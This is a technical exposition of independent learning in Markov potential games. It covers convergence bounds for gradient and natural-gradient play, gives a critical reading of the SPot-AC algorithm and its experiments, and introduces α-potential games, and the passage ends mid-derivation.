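In a Markov potential game (MPG), players who each follow the gradient of their own value are together performing gradient ascent on a single function, the potential Φ, even if none of them knows it exists. The players still change one another's environment, but each round of small updates raises Φ. Leonardos et al. and Zhang, Ren and Li used this observation to prove convergence in parallel work in 2021.

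### Separate gradients, one ascent

In gradient play, each player updates its table of action probabilities by the rule

π_i ← Proj( π_i + η ∇_i V_i(π) )

Here V_i(π) is player i's value averaged over a starting distribution μ, ∇_i is the gradient with respect to player i's own probabilities, and η is the step size. Proj moves the result to the nearest table with valid probabilities in every state. All players update simultaneously.

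The entry of the gradient for action a_i in state s is

d(s) Q_i(s, a_i) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the game spends in s. Q_i(s, a_i) is player i's long-run return from taking a_i once in s, when the others keep their current policies and player i goes back to its own afterwards. Player i can estimate both from its own experience.

In an MPG, values split as V_i = Φ + U_i, where U_i depends only on the other players' policies. The gradient of U_i with respect to player i's own probabilities is therefore zero, so ∇_i V_i = ∇_i Φ, which is player i's part of the full gradient of Φ. Projecting each player's table separately gives the same result as projecting all of them together, because the squared distance between two joint policies is a sum of one term per player. One round of independent updates is therefore exactly one step of projected gradient ascent on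 Φ.

If the values have no potential, the players' gradients need not be components of any single function's gradient. In the two-state counterexample to the claims of Mguni and colleagues, player 1's gradient at the optimum of the dual MDP points towards state 0, while the gradient of B points towards state 1.

The two drivers who choose between identical north and south roads are a simple example of the ascent. If they go north with probabilities p and q, each update with step size η changes p by η(1 − 2q)/2 and q by η(1 − 2p)/2. As long as both probabilities stay between 0 and 1, each update multiplies p + q − 1 by 1 − η and p − q by 1 + η. With η = 0.1 and a start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the drivers are on separate roads after 25 updates. But if η is 2 or more and both start on the north road, they switch roads together forever, so the steps must be small.

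### From a flat point to a near-equilibrium

How small the steps must be depends on how sharply Φ curves. Φ is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance that the policies move. Leonardos and colleagues give

β = 2nγA_max / (1 − γ)³

where n is the number of players and A_max is the largest number of actions that any player has. They set η = 1/β.

Let g be the length of the players' joint step divided by η. Because Φ is smooth, each update raises it by at least g²/(2β). Φ can rise by at most Φ_max in total, so among any T updates, at least one has g² ≤ 2βΦ_max / T.

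After an update with a small g, the policies are at a nearly flat point of Φ, where no change in the probabilities raises Φ at a rate above 2g. In an MPG, this means that no player can gain much by deviating alone, however drastic the deviation. This follows from a property called gradient domination, which Agarwal and co-authors had established for a single decision-maker. For most functions, near-flatness would guarantee little, because a flat point can be a saddle or a poor local maximum.

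To derive it, fix the other players' policies and suppose that player i switches to a best response. Let m(s) be the extra return that player i would get in state s by taking its best action once and then going back to its current policy. This is never negative, because some action is always at least as good as the player's average. The gain from switching is at most

Σ_s d*(s) m(s) / (1 − γ)

where d*(s) is the share of time that the game spends in s after the switch. Now compare this with the slope of player i's value in the direction of the policy that takes the best single action in every state, which is

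Σ_s d(s) m(s) / (1 − γ)

The two sums differ only in how they weight the states. Let D, the distribution mismatch coefficient, be the largest ratio, over all joint policies and states, of the share of time a policy spends in a state to the starting probability of that state. Then d*(s) is at most D μ(s), and d(s) is at least (1 − γ) μ(s) because the game starts in s with probability μ(s). The gain is therefore at most D / (1 − γ) times the slope.

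This step needs a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability. Otherwise a player's gradient can be 0 because the game never reaches the state where the player is making a mistake.

The slope is at most 2g times the length of the change in player i's table. Leonardos and colleagues use √S for this length, where S is the number of states. No player can therefore gain more than 2√S D g / (1 − γ) by deviating, so a nearly flat point of Φ is an approximate equilibrium. As in one-shot potential games, this equilibrium need not maximise Φ.

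### How many updates the proof requires

Requiring the largest possible gain to be at most ε, and solving for T, gives the bound of Leonardos and colleagues. If players use step size 1/β, at least one of the first

T = 16 n γ D² S A_max Φ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, whatever policies they start from.

In a game with two players, two states and two actions per player, D is at most 2 if the game is equally likely to start in either state, because the fraction of time a policy spends in a state is at most 1 and each state has starting probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, Φ_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 16 × 2 × 0.9 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 460.8 and the denominator is 0.00001 × 0.01, so T is about 4.6 billion. The step size is about 0.00014. Halving ε makes T four times as large, and raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by about 110,000.

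Two constants in the formula are slightly too small. The first is β, whose factor γ makes T equal to 0 when γ = 0, even though players in a one-shot game still have something to learn. When γ = 0, the value is linear in the policy if there is one player, but with several players it contains products of their probabilities and so has curvature. The step size in Zhang, Ren and Li has no factor γ. The second constant is the distance between two deterministic policies that differ in every state, which is √(2S), not √S. With both corrections, the example needs about 10 billion updates.

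A game this small should converge much sooner than the bound suggests, because the formula multiplies several worst cases together. β is an upper limit on the curvature in every game of a given size. In the drivers' game, the formula without γ gives 8, but the true curvature along valid changes of probability is 1. D covers the case where the relevant deviation leads to the states that the current policies visit least. The proof also counts only the smallest possible rise in Φ for each update. The bound is too loose for planning a training run, but it is useful because it grows polynomially, and only linearly in the number of players.

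The bound in *Gradient play in stochastic games* replaces (1 − γ)⁵ with (1 − γ)³ and D with a coefficient that can be as large as D / (1 − γ), so in the worst case the two bounds differ only by a constant. Zhang, Ren and Li guarantee more about the run as a whole. The average squared gain from deviating is at most ε², and with exact gradients the largest gain tends to 0, so late policies are all close to equilibrium. They also compare their bound with the bound for a central controller that runs the same method on joint actions. For ten players with two actions each, the independent learners' bound contains a factor of 20 and the controller's a factor of 1,024, but the controller finds the best joint policy.

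### Estimating the gradient from play

So far the players have known their exact gradients. In the sampled version of Leonardos and colleagues, the players estimate these gradients from episodes that start from μ and continue after each step with probability γ. Each player multiplies its total reward in an episode by the sum of the gradients of log π_i(a | s) over the steps, a vector that points towards making the actions it took more likely. The average of this estimate over many episodes approaches the true gradient.

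The estimate divides by the probability of the action taken, so it varies wildly when a player takes an action its policy rarely chooses. To limit this variation, each player chooses uniformly at random with a small probability, set to ε². Leonardos and colleagues conclude that at least one of the first O(1/ε⁶) policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium in expectation. Halving ε now multiplies the bound on the number of updates by 64.

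The sixth power is plausible, but the full formula is not:

T = 48(1 − γ) A_max Φ_max D⁴S² / (ε⁶γ³)

In the example it gives about 840 million updates, fewer than with exact gradients, and for a fixed Φ_max the number falls as players become more patient. This seems to happen because the proof compares the length of a step with a threshold meant for g, which is that length divided by the step size. The proof for exact gradients makes the same mistake twice, and the two errors cancel. They don't cancel here, and correcting the mistake keeps the factor 1/ε⁶ but brings back a high power of 1 / (1 − γ).

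Zhang, Ren and Li object that an unbiased estimate is hard to obtain in general. In their algorithm, all players hold their policies fixed for a long stretch of play, while each one counts how often its actions lead from one state to another and averages its own rewards. Each player uses these to build a model of the MDP it faces when the others' policies are fixed, computes the gradient from that model, and updates its policy. They assume that, after some fixed number of steps, every state has at least a certain probability of occurring, whatever the players do. The total amount of play again grows as 1/ε⁶, and linearly in the number of players.

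Non-stationarity accounts for much of the data these learners need. A single learner in a fixed environment can reuse old data, but here each learner's environment changes when the others update their policies, so data from before the last update are out of date.

### Rarely visited states and large games

The factor d(s) in the gradient causes a practical problem. If the game spends a thousandth of its time in some state, the gradient there is a thousandth as large as it would otherwise be, and players learn correspondingly slowly in that state. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove the factor, so that player i's update in each state is

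π_i(· | s) ← Proj( π_i(· | s) + η Q_i(s, ·) )

This is no longer gradient ascent on Φ, and the earlier proof does not apply. Ding and colleagues instead bound how much Φ changes when several players switch at once, by separating each player's own improvement from the interactions between players. One of their two bounds is, up to a constant,

min(κ, S)⁴ A N C / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

where N is the number of players, A the number of actions each has, C the range of Φ, and κ the same mismatch coefficient as D. The number of states no longer appears as a separate factor. If κ is 2, a game with a million states has the same bound as a game with two. If κ is as large as S, however, the bound grows as S⁴, whereas that of Leonardos and colleagues grows as S³. The gain is therefore largest when the starting distribution already covers the states that players are likely to visit.

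When a game has very many states, a player cannot store a table of Q_i. Ding and colleagues assume instead that each player's Q_i is a weighted sum of known features of the state and the player's own action, and they have players estimate the weights by linear regression on their own samples. The amount of data needed then grows as 1/ε⁵, even with infinitely many states. The result also applies to ordinary tables, where it improves on the earlier 1/ε⁶. They give another method, for two players, that converges both when the players share all rewards and when their interests are opposed.

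### The natural gradient

The natural gradient rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. If each player's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its parameters, this leads to a simple rule: player i multiplies each probability π_i(a_i | s) by

exp( η A_i(s, a_i) / (1 − γ) )

and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A_i(s, a_i) is the advantage of the action, that is, Q_i(s, a_i) minus player i's value in s. Rarely visited states learn as fast as the others here too, since d(s) cancels.

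In *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) prove that when each player follows its own natural gradient, the players together also perform natural gradient ascent on Φ. Because the players randomise independently, the scaling matrix for the joint policy has a separate block for each player, so each can compute its own part of the rescaled gradient. If η is below a threshold that shrinks with the square of the number of players, Φ rises at every update until the policies stop changing.

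This rule can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium. An action with probability 0 keeps probability 0 whatever its advantage, so two drivers who are certain to go north would always go north. Fox and colleagues therefore require every action to start with a positive probability. If the policies then converged to a point where some unused action had a positive advantage, that action's probability would rise at every update close to that point, so it could not tend to 0. The limit must therefore be an equilibrium.

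Their result is about the final policy, not just some policy along the way, but it gives no convergence rate. "Always" in the title is too strong, because the proof assumes that the points at which the rule stops are isolated from one another. This assumption fails, for instance, if a player has two actions that have the same effect, since every way of dividing probability between them is then equally good.

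Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, add a rate for the same rule. In the earlier proofs, an update raises Φ by at least a constant times the square of the largest gain from deviating. Since Φ has a limited range, the sum of the squared gains is limited, which leads to 1/ε². Sun and colleagues show that the rise is at least a constant times the gain itself, which leads to 1/ε. The average gain over K updates is at most

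(2Mφ_max / (K(1 − γ))) × (1 + 2√n φ_max / (cδ(1 − γ)))

Here φ_max is the largest single-step value of the potential, and 1/M is the smallest share of time that any joint policy spends in any state. The quantity c is the smallest probability that any player gives to its best actions during the run, and δ is the smallest difference in advantage between a player's best and next-best actions.

In the small example, M is at most 20. With φ_max = 1, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an average gain of 0.1 takes about 2.3 million updates. For a potential with the same range, the bound of Leonardos and colleagues is 46 billion updates.

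The improvement depends on δ, which can be arbitrarily small. Sun and colleagues relax the requirement so that δ need only tend to a positive limit, and the 1/ε rate then applies after a finite but unknown number of updates. In their test on a random three-player game with identical rewards, δ settled at a positive value. But the condition generally fails when players approach an equilibrium in which they randomise. If the two drivers start with the same probability of going north, they approach the equilibrium in which both choose at random, and the difference between the two roads shrinks to 0. The bound also assumes exact gradients and isolated stationary points.

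### Learning continuously from one's own rewards

In all the sampled methods above, players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, and they start and stop these phases together. The algorithm in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) has no such phases. After every step of play, each player uses the reward it just received to adjust an estimate q_i(s, a_i) of its long-run return. It also moves its policy in the state just visited a little way towards the action with the highest estimate. With a small fixed probability it acts at random, so that it keeps trying every action.

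The step sizes of both updates shrink over time, but those of the policies shrink faster. For example, after n visits the estimates can use a step proportional to n^(−0.6) and the policies one proportional to n^(−0.9). The policies eventually change so slowly relative to the estimates that the environment is almost fixed while the estimates update. Each player's estimates therefore come to match its true returns under the current policies. Moving towards the action with the highest return then has a positive inner product with the gradient of Φ, so Φ rises, apart from small errors due to the random actions.

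This setting is closest to strictly independent learning. Players can use different step sizes, as long as the ratios between them stay within fixed limits. But Maheshwari and colleagues assume that any state can follow any other in a single step, whatever the players do.

The main theorem of Maheshwari and colleagues guarantees only that the policies approach the set of joint policies for which Φ is at least as high as at the worst ε-equilibrium. This set can contain policies that are far from equilibrium. In the drivers' game, the worst equilibrium is the one in which both drivers choose at random, with φ = −2.5. If one driver always goes north and the other does so with probability 0.4, then φ = −2.4, so this pair of policies is in the set, even though the second driver could reduce its expected delay from 1.4 to 1. Under further assumptions about Φ and the set of equilibria, Maheshwari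 and colleagues prove convergence to approximate equilibria, but they give no rate.

### What the experiments test

Leonardos and colleagues tested gradient play on a game in which eight players each choose one of four locations, A to D. A player's reward is the number of players at its location times that location's weight, which is lowest for A and highest for D. If more than four players choose the same location, the game moves from a "safe" state to a "distancing" state, where everyone's reward is much lower. The game returns to the safe state only when no location has more than two players.

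In all ten runs, the players learned to split evenly between C and D in the safe state, which keeps them there, and to spread out two by two in the distancing state. The step size was 0.0001, about 6,000 times as large as the proof allows. Runs with a step size of 0.001 did not converge reliably. Giving each player its own random step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005 also worked and was faster.

The game is not an MPG, however. Suppose that three players always choose D and three others always choose A, B and C. In the safe state, player 1 chooses between D and A, and player 2 between D and B. The game moves to the distancing state only if both choose D. In that state, player 1 always chooses A and player 2 always chooses D. If the two players take turns switching their choices in the safe state, they return to their original choices after four switches. In an MPG, the gains to the switching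 players would sum to 0. Here, with γ = 0.99 as in the experiment, they sum to 99 × (4w_D − 2w_A), where w_D and w_A are the weights of D and A. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theorem, but it is evidence that gradient play can succeed in games the theorem doesn't cover.

Fox and colleagues used the same game and added one in which players travel through a network, where the delay on each link depends on how many players take it. They call this an MPG, but in general it is one only if players ignore one another's positions, and the states in their experiment include every player's position. Suppose two players go from the start to a or b, then to c or d, and then to the destination. Each link costs 1 per player using it, except that the link from b to d costs 5. If player 2 goes through b and chooses c or d according to where player 1 is, player 1 can influence player 2's route.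 A sequence of policy switches, made by one player at a time and ending at the starting policies, can then change the switching players' costs by −4 in total.

With four players on the network, the ordinary gradient took about 2,000 updates to settle and the natural gradient about 50. With five or more players, the ordinary gradient had not settled after 3,000 updates, while the natural gradient took fewer than 100 even with eight. Fox and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001 for both methods, but the same step size affects the two updates differently, so part of the gap may come from tuning. Sun and colleagues later tuned the natural gradient's step size in the game with four locations and found it faster than the other methods they tried.

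### Which equilibrium the players reach

An MPG can have many equilibria, and the convergence theorems do not determine which one the players will reach. Zhang, Ren and Li describe two kinds. Strict equilibria, which attract players who start close enough, are exactly the strict local maxima of Φ. Equilibria in which every player gives every action a positive probability are saddle points unless Φ is constant, so there is always a nearby joint policy with a higher Φ.

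The drivers' game has both kinds. Using separate roads is a strict equilibrium, with a delay of 1 for each driver. Choosing at random is a saddle, with an expected delay of 1.5 each. Almost any difference between the drivers' starting probabilities grows until they are on separate roads. But if they start with exactly the same probabilities, as they would if they ran identical copies of a program with fixed starting values, exact gradient play keeps them identical and leads them to the saddle. Sampling noise would normally break the tie. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether gradient play in MPGs reaches a deterministic equilibrium from most starting points, as some learning rules do in one-shot potential games.

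The region from which a strict equilibrium provably attracts players is tiny. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that it has a radius of at least

Δ(1 − γ)³ / (8nS Σ_i A_i)

where Δ measures how much worse the next-best actions are and A_i is the number of actions of player i. For two players, two states, two actions each, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, this is about 0.000008. The true region can be far larger, as their experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests.

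A strict equilibrium can also be a bad one. Suppose two players both receive 10 if both choose action 0, 1 if both choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. If both start by choosing action 0 with probability 5%, action 0 earns each of them 0.5 on average and action 1 earns 0.95, so both move towards action 1 and end up with 1 instead of 10. They need to start above 1/11, or about 9%, for the gradient to lead them to the better equilibrium. A central controller that solved the dual MDP would choose action 0 for both.

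In this game, the players share an interest in reaching the maximum of Φ. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximum is mutual defection, and gradient play leads there from every starting point, even though both players would do better by cooperating. The usual measure of this kind of loss is the price of anarchy, which compares the total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost. Its exact values are known for many one-shot congestion games, but Leonardos and colleagues list its extension to MPGs as an open problem.

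### What the players must agree on

The learners are independent in that they do not exchange information, but the proofs still require them to behave alike in several ways, such as using the same step size. In the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues, the formula for this shared step size η contains the number of players and the largest number of actions any player has, which a strictly independent learner does not know.

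The players can use different step sizes, but they need a common upper limit, which someone has to choose cautiously in advance. If each player i uses its own step size η_i of at most 1/β, its change of policy still raises Φ by at least β/2 times the squared length of that change, after allowing for the changes that the others make at the same time. Players with very small steps slow the process but do not reverse it.

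Timing also matters for the methods that learn from samples in phases. If one player changes its policy while another is still collecting data, the second player's estimate mixes data from two environments. In the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, each player randomly draws the number of steps it will observe in an episode. The episode lasts until every player has finished, so all players have to find out when that is. The continuous method of Maheshwari and colleagues has no phases, but every player's estimates must still adapt faster in the long run than every other player's policy.

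Finally, all players must use a suitable learning rule. A player who never learns does not prevent the others from converging, because an MPG with one player's policy fixed is still an MPG for the rest. The other players reach an approximate equilibrium among themselves, although the fixed player may not be playing a best response. Players who change their policies too quickly are a greater problem, as in the example of the drivers who keep switching roads together.

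## The SPot-AC algorithm and its experiments

If an optimal policy of the dual MDP were always a Nash equilibrium, players could find an equilibrium by learning φ and then cooperating to maximise its discounted sum. Mguni and colleagues built two learning methods on this idea. SPotQ (stochastic potential Q-learning) needs φ as an input, while SPot-AC (stochastic potential actor-critic) estimates φ from the players' rewards. Both rely on the refuted Theorem 1 for their guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, but SPot-AC did well in the published experiments.

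### Learning with φ as the reward

SPotQ keeps an estimate F(s, a) of the discounted sum of φ when the players take joint action a in state s and then play optimally for φ. For each recorded move from s to s′, it computes the target

φ(s, a) + γ max_a′ F(s′, a′)

and fits F to these targets by least squares. Repeating this amounts to value iteration on samples, so SPotQ does not need the transition probabilities. The maximum runs over all joint actions, which makes each target expensive to compute when there are many players.

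In 2020, Mguni had proposed a version for known transition probabilities. In each state, the players face a one-shot team game in which everyone receives φ plus the discounted value of B at the next state. They find the best joint action through a form of fictitious play.

SPot-AC repeats four steps:

- The players act on their current policies and store the states, the joint actions and everyone's rewards.
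- They use the stored rewards to train a neural network φ̂, which estimates φ.
- They update F, the "critic", with φ̂ as the reward.
- Each player adjusts its own policy, the "actor", in the direction that raises F.

In the last step, each player needs only the slope of F with respect to its own action, so no player has to search over joint actions. The players may therefore stop at a joint policy where no single player can raise B but two players together could. The critic's target as printed still contains the search over joint actions.

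Mguni and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in φ̂. If φ̂ is within ε of φ everywhere, the maximum discounted sums of φ̂ and φ differ by at most ε(2 − γ) / (1 − γ), or 101ε for their experiments' γ of 0.99. Coming close to the maximum of B limits what any player can gain by deviating in a Markov potential game (MPG) with potential B, but not in other state-transitive games.

### Estimating φ

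Finding φ directly from its definition means comparing rewards across all joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players. Mguni and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards vary smoothly with continuous states and actions. The stage-wise condition then means that R_i and φ have the same slope in player i's action, and state transitivity means that they have the same slope in the state. Their Proposition 1 combines the two:

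E[ ∇ log π_i(a_i | s) × (∂/∂a_i + ∂/∂s)(R_i − φ)(s, a) ] = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of player i's policy. SPot-AC trains φ̂ to bring the square of this expression close to 0 for all players, at randomly chosen states and policy parameters. The policies are nearly deterministic, because the error from using random actions in place of fixed ones shrinks with the variance of the policies. For the routing games in their experiments, Mguni and colleagues report that φ̂ settled after about 200 training iterations.

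A φ that meets both conditions satisfies the equation in Proposition 1, but so do other functions. The equation adds the two slopes, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. With two players, if φ satisfies it, so does φ + s − a_1 − a_2, which gives the players an extra reason to choose low actions. The average also removes any error in the slope that does not vary with a_i, because ∇ log π_i averages to 0, so φ + 5a_1 satisfies the equation too. Squaring the error at each sampled action before averaging would rule out φ + 5a_1, but the way to rule out φ + s − a_1 − a_2 is to penalise the two slopes separately.

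The Cournot duopoly shows how much this can matter. Two firms choose quantities a_1 and a_2 and sell at a price that falls as the total rises. If the price minus the unit cost is 3 − a_1 − a_2, the potential is

φ = 3(a_1 + a_2) − a_1² − a_2² − a_1 a_2

and its maximum, where each firm produces 1 and earns 1, is the equilibrium. Mguni and colleagues check their method on this kind of game by matching the slopes of R_i and φ term by term, which does give the right potential. But the averaged equation determines only the coefficients of a_1² and a_2². If we replace the 3 in φ with 6, the equation still holds, and the maximum moves to 2 units per firm, where each firm loses 2.

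The main text also says that SPot-AC converges to equilibrium in the Cournot game, but the appendix contains only the algebra and no learning results. Because the game is one-shot, an experiment on it could not have tested whether values inherit a potential.

### Are the players independent learners?

Mguni and colleagues write that SPot-AC lets "independent agents" learn an equilibrium. These agents are not independent learners in the strict sense, because in the main version the players learn from everyone's actions and rewards and train one critic together. After training, each player's policy depends only on the state, so the players can act independently.

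A distributed version removes the sharing of rewards. Each player i keeps its own parameters ρ_i for φ̂ and a running estimate κ_i of the average gradient across players. It updates them by the rules

ρ_i ← Σ_j c_ij ρ_j − α κ_i

κ_i ← Σ_j c_ij κ_j + (change in player i's own gradient)

where c_ij is the weight that player i puts on player j's numbers and α is a step size. The players' parameters move towards a consensus, and κ_i lets each player follow the average gradient while computing only its own. The players still observe one another's actions, and they exchange parameters and gradient estimates at every step, so they are not independent learners either.

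The players need some exchange of this kind, because R_i always satisfies player i's own condition. A player with no information from the others could set φ̂ = R_i and have an error of 0, which would make it an ordinary independent learner. Mguni and colleagues include the consensus constraint to prevent this. They state in a footnote that the method can run on each player's own data, given more of it, but this can be true only if the players still exchange parameters.

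More recently, Chen and Maheshwari (2026), in *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems*, used a similar exchange to look for the shared function whose largest mismatch with any player's change in payoff is as small as possible. They therefore also estimate how far the game is from having a potential. Each player evaluates only its own payoffs and sends its parameters to its neighbours, but a central coordinator chooses which deviations to test. The error bound for the players' part of the computation shrinks roughly as K^(−1/4) after K steps, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. SPot-AC has no comparable measure of whether its φ̂ is a good potential.

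### Exploitability in Braess's paradox

The most direct test of equilibrium uses a small routing game based on Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey longer. In the standard example, drivers choose between two routes, each with one link whose delay equals the fraction of traffic on it and one link with a fixed delay of 1. Traffic splits evenly, so everyone has a delay of 1.5. If a shortcut with no delay then connects the two variable links, every driver's best choice is to use both, and everyone's delay rises to 2.

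Mguni and colleagues measured exploitability, the average amount that players could gain by switching to a best response. They compared SPot-AC with five other methods:

| Method | What each player learns to maximise | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| SPot-AC | estimated φ | 0.0084 |
| Independent Q-learning | own reward | 0.0122 |
| DDPG | own reward | 0.0234 |
| MADDPG | own reward | 0.0274 |
| COVDN | total reward | 0.0373 |
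| COMIX | total reward | 0.139 |

DDPG is an actor-critic method for a single decision-maker, and MADDPG extends it with critics that see all players' actions during training. COVDN and COMIX train the players as a team. In Braess's paradox, a team would avoid the shortcut, but each player would then have an incentive to use it, so the high exploitability of COVDN and COMIX is unsurprising.

SPot-AC has the lowest estimated exploitability, but independent Q-learning, which never estimates a potential, comes second and is 0.0038 higher. The table gives no spread across runs. Mguni and colleagues explain that some estimates were negative because they only approximated the best responses. True exploitability is never negative, since a player can always keep its current policy, so the negative values mean that the method sometimes missed gains the players could have made. Such a small difference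 is therefore weak evidence that learning φ helped.

The measure also covers only the states reached during play. In the terms of *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026), it tests for a Nash equilibrium from a given starting distribution, whereas Mguni and colleagues aim for a Markov perfect equilibrium, which requires a best response in every state.

### Larger routing games

In the larger games, two to eight players each send a divisible load through a network. The state is the amount of each player's load at each node, and an action divides the load at a node among the outgoing links. Congestion lowers the players' rewards at every step. Mguni and colleagues ran each experiment five times, on networks with 20 nodes and on larger ones, which have 40 nodes according to the text and 59 according to a figure caption.

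SPot-AC earned about as much as COMIX and COVDN, while DDPG and MADDPG earned less and varied more between runs. Mguni and colleagues treated high returns as a sign of equilibrium because they chose networks in which equilibrium play is also best for the group. These networks lack the conflict between individual and group interests that makes Braess's paradox informative. Methods that maximise the total reward, such as COMIX and COVDN, also do well on them, so the returns cannot show that SPot-AC learned to respond optimally to self-interested players.

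The theory may not cover these games in any case. Mguni and colleagues call them "non-atomic", a term for traffic made up of countless negligible drivers, but a few players with large loads behave differently. Suppose player i minimises its flow f_i on a link times a delay d that depends on the total flow. A potential exists only if the players' mixed second derivatives match. These are d′ + f_i d″ for player i and d′ + f_j d″ for player j, so they match at all flows only if d″ = 0, meaning that the delay is a straight-line function of total flow.

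State transitivity would fail even then, because the difference between the players' rewards changes with the state. If player 1's load has arrived and player 2's has not, only player 2 incurs a penalty. If their positions are swapped, only player 1 does.

### Coordination Navigation

In the Coordination Navigation experiments, agents trained with SPot-AC got closer to the targets and had fewer collisions than those trained with DDPG or MADDPG. These measures reflect the group's performance and don't show whether a player could gain by deviating.

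The setting also differs from the one in which Mguni and colleagues derived their method. Proposition 1 requires rewards to be differentiable in the action, but players here choose among five discrete moves (up, down, left, right or stay). The game is not state transitive either, so no φ can meet both conditions that φ̂ is supposed to satisfy. The good results are evidence that training on a shared reward can help players coordinate, even when that reward is not an exact potential.

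### The two ablations

Mguni and colleagues also changed the routing rewards gradually to see when SPot-AC would stop working. In one experiment, with four or six players, the rewards were

R_i(s, a) = J(s, a) + c L_i(s, a_-i)

with c from 0 to 5. J is a common reward, and L_i is a dummy term. The game is a team game at c = 0 and has the stage-wise potential J for every c. SPot-AC kept a higher average return than DDPG and MADDPG, and COMIX and COVDN did about as well as SPot-AC. Mguni and colleagues attribute the decline of the DDPG-based methods to their "team-game requirement", but DDPG has no such requirement, since each player maximises its own reward.

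Raising c is a good test for the failure of Theorem 1 because it enlarges the dummy terms without changing the dual MDP. In the two-state counterexample, if player 1's reward is φ − c a_2 instead of φ − a_2, then player 1 receives 1 in state 0 and 1.5 − c in state 1 when player 2 matches the state. The dual optimum, which keeps the game in state 1, is an equilibrium as long as c is at most 0.5. Above that, with γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, player 1 can gain 9(c − 0.5) by deviating, which is 40.5 at c = 5. A plot of exploitability against c would have shown any such pattern in the routing games, but Mguni and colleagues plotted average returns.

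In the other experiment, with four players, the rewards were

R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + c J(s, a)

with c from 0 to 0.5. Here the r_i have a potential, and J is now a generic function meant to destroy it. SPot-AC tolerated small values of c and did worse at larger ones, while the DDPG-based methods declined faster. As printed, however, J has no player index. If J is the same function for everyone, adding it to all rewards just changes the potential from φ to φ + cJ, and the game remains a potential game at every stage. The experiment tests robustness only if J differed between players.

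None of the published experiments uses a game in which the dual optimum is known not to be an equilibrium. In Fardno and Zahedi's game, a version of SPot-AC that learned φ perfectly and maximised B would still settle on the wrong joint policy.

### Measuring the remaining incentive to deviate

A method can avoid relying on Theorem 1 by checking its final policies against the players' own values. In *NePPO*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) learn a shared function Φ of whole policies instead of a stage-wise φ. They first train the players as a team to maximise Φ, until no player alone can raise it. They then train a best response for each player's own value, and add the amount this response lowers Φ to the amount it raises the player's value. Neither amount can be negative, so if their sum is at most α for every player, no player can gain more than α by deviating alone, and the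 joint policy is an α-Nash equilibrium. This argument does not require the game to have a potential.

In the two-state game with c = 1, using B as Φ gives player 1 a sum of 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 at the dual optimum, which reveals the problem. NePPO would then adjust Φ to reduce this sum, which would be 0 for a function whose maximum is the true equilibrium. The guarantee assumes exact best responses, but reinforcement learning only approximates them. The players also train jointly, so they are not independent learners.

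The players could also learn from φ̂ only at the start of training and then from their own rewards, so that a player with a reason to leave the dual optimum could do so. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) proposes a similar method for one-shot games, in which learners start with rewards from an approximating ordinal potential game and later return to the original rewards. In simulations, the approximation sped up learning but sometimes lowered the average reward. The paper leaves the extension to stochastic games for future work.

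## Games that are only approximately potential

The discounted potential B may be close to an exact potential even in state-transitive games where it is not one. If a shared function tracks every player's value with a small error, players who maximise that function have little to gain by deviating. The usefulness of the inheritance claim as an approximation therefore depends on how large the error can be.

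### α-potential functions

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, define the mismatch between a function Φ and a game as the largest value of

| [V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i) − V_i(s; π_i, π_-i)] − [Φ_s(π_i′, π_-i) − Φ_s(π_i, π_-i)] |

over all players, states and policies. The α of a game is the smallest mismatch that any function can achieve, and a function that achieves it is an α-potential function. In a Markov potential game (MPG), α is 0.

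If a joint policy maximises Φ_s from every state s, it is an α-Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates cannot raise Φ_s, and the player's value rises by at most α more than Φ_s does. If the joint policy is only within ε of the maximum, no player can gain more than α + ε. The same argument works for any function whose mismatch is known, so there is no need to find the function with the smallest mismatch.

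There may be no joint policy that maximises Φ_s from every state s. Maximising the average of Φ_s over the S states instead gives a joint policy from which no player can raise their average value by more than α by deviating. A best response never lowers the player's value from any state, so it gains at most Sα from any one state.

Every finite stochastic game has an α-potential function. The zero function has a finite mismatch, and Guo and colleagues use a compactness argument to show that some function attains the minimum mismatch. Liu and colleagues object that α "could be arbitrarily large", but Etesami (2026) points out in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* that α is at most 1 / (1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because a constant function achieves that. An α near this bound is useless, though, since no player could gain more than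 that by deviating anyway.

The closed-path test gives a lower limit on α. The changes in Φ sum to 0 around a closed path, so if the movers' gains sum to L over m moves, the change in Φ must differ from the mover's gain by at least |L|/m on some move. In one round of matching pennies, the gains sum to 8 over four moves, so α is at least 2. It is exactly 2 because no payoff changes by more than 2, so a constant Φ achieves this limit. For the same reason, every joint policy in this game is an α-Nash equilibrium.

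### How far B can be from a potential

In a state-transitive game, V_i = B + G_i, where G_i is the expected discounted sum of player i's dummy terms. The mismatch of B is therefore the largest change in G_i that player i can cause by changing its own policy.

At the first step, player i's policy cannot affect its expected dummy term. At every later step, the expected dummy terms before and after the change both lie between the smallest and largest values of F_i, so they differ by at most the range of F_i. Adding up the discounted differences gives

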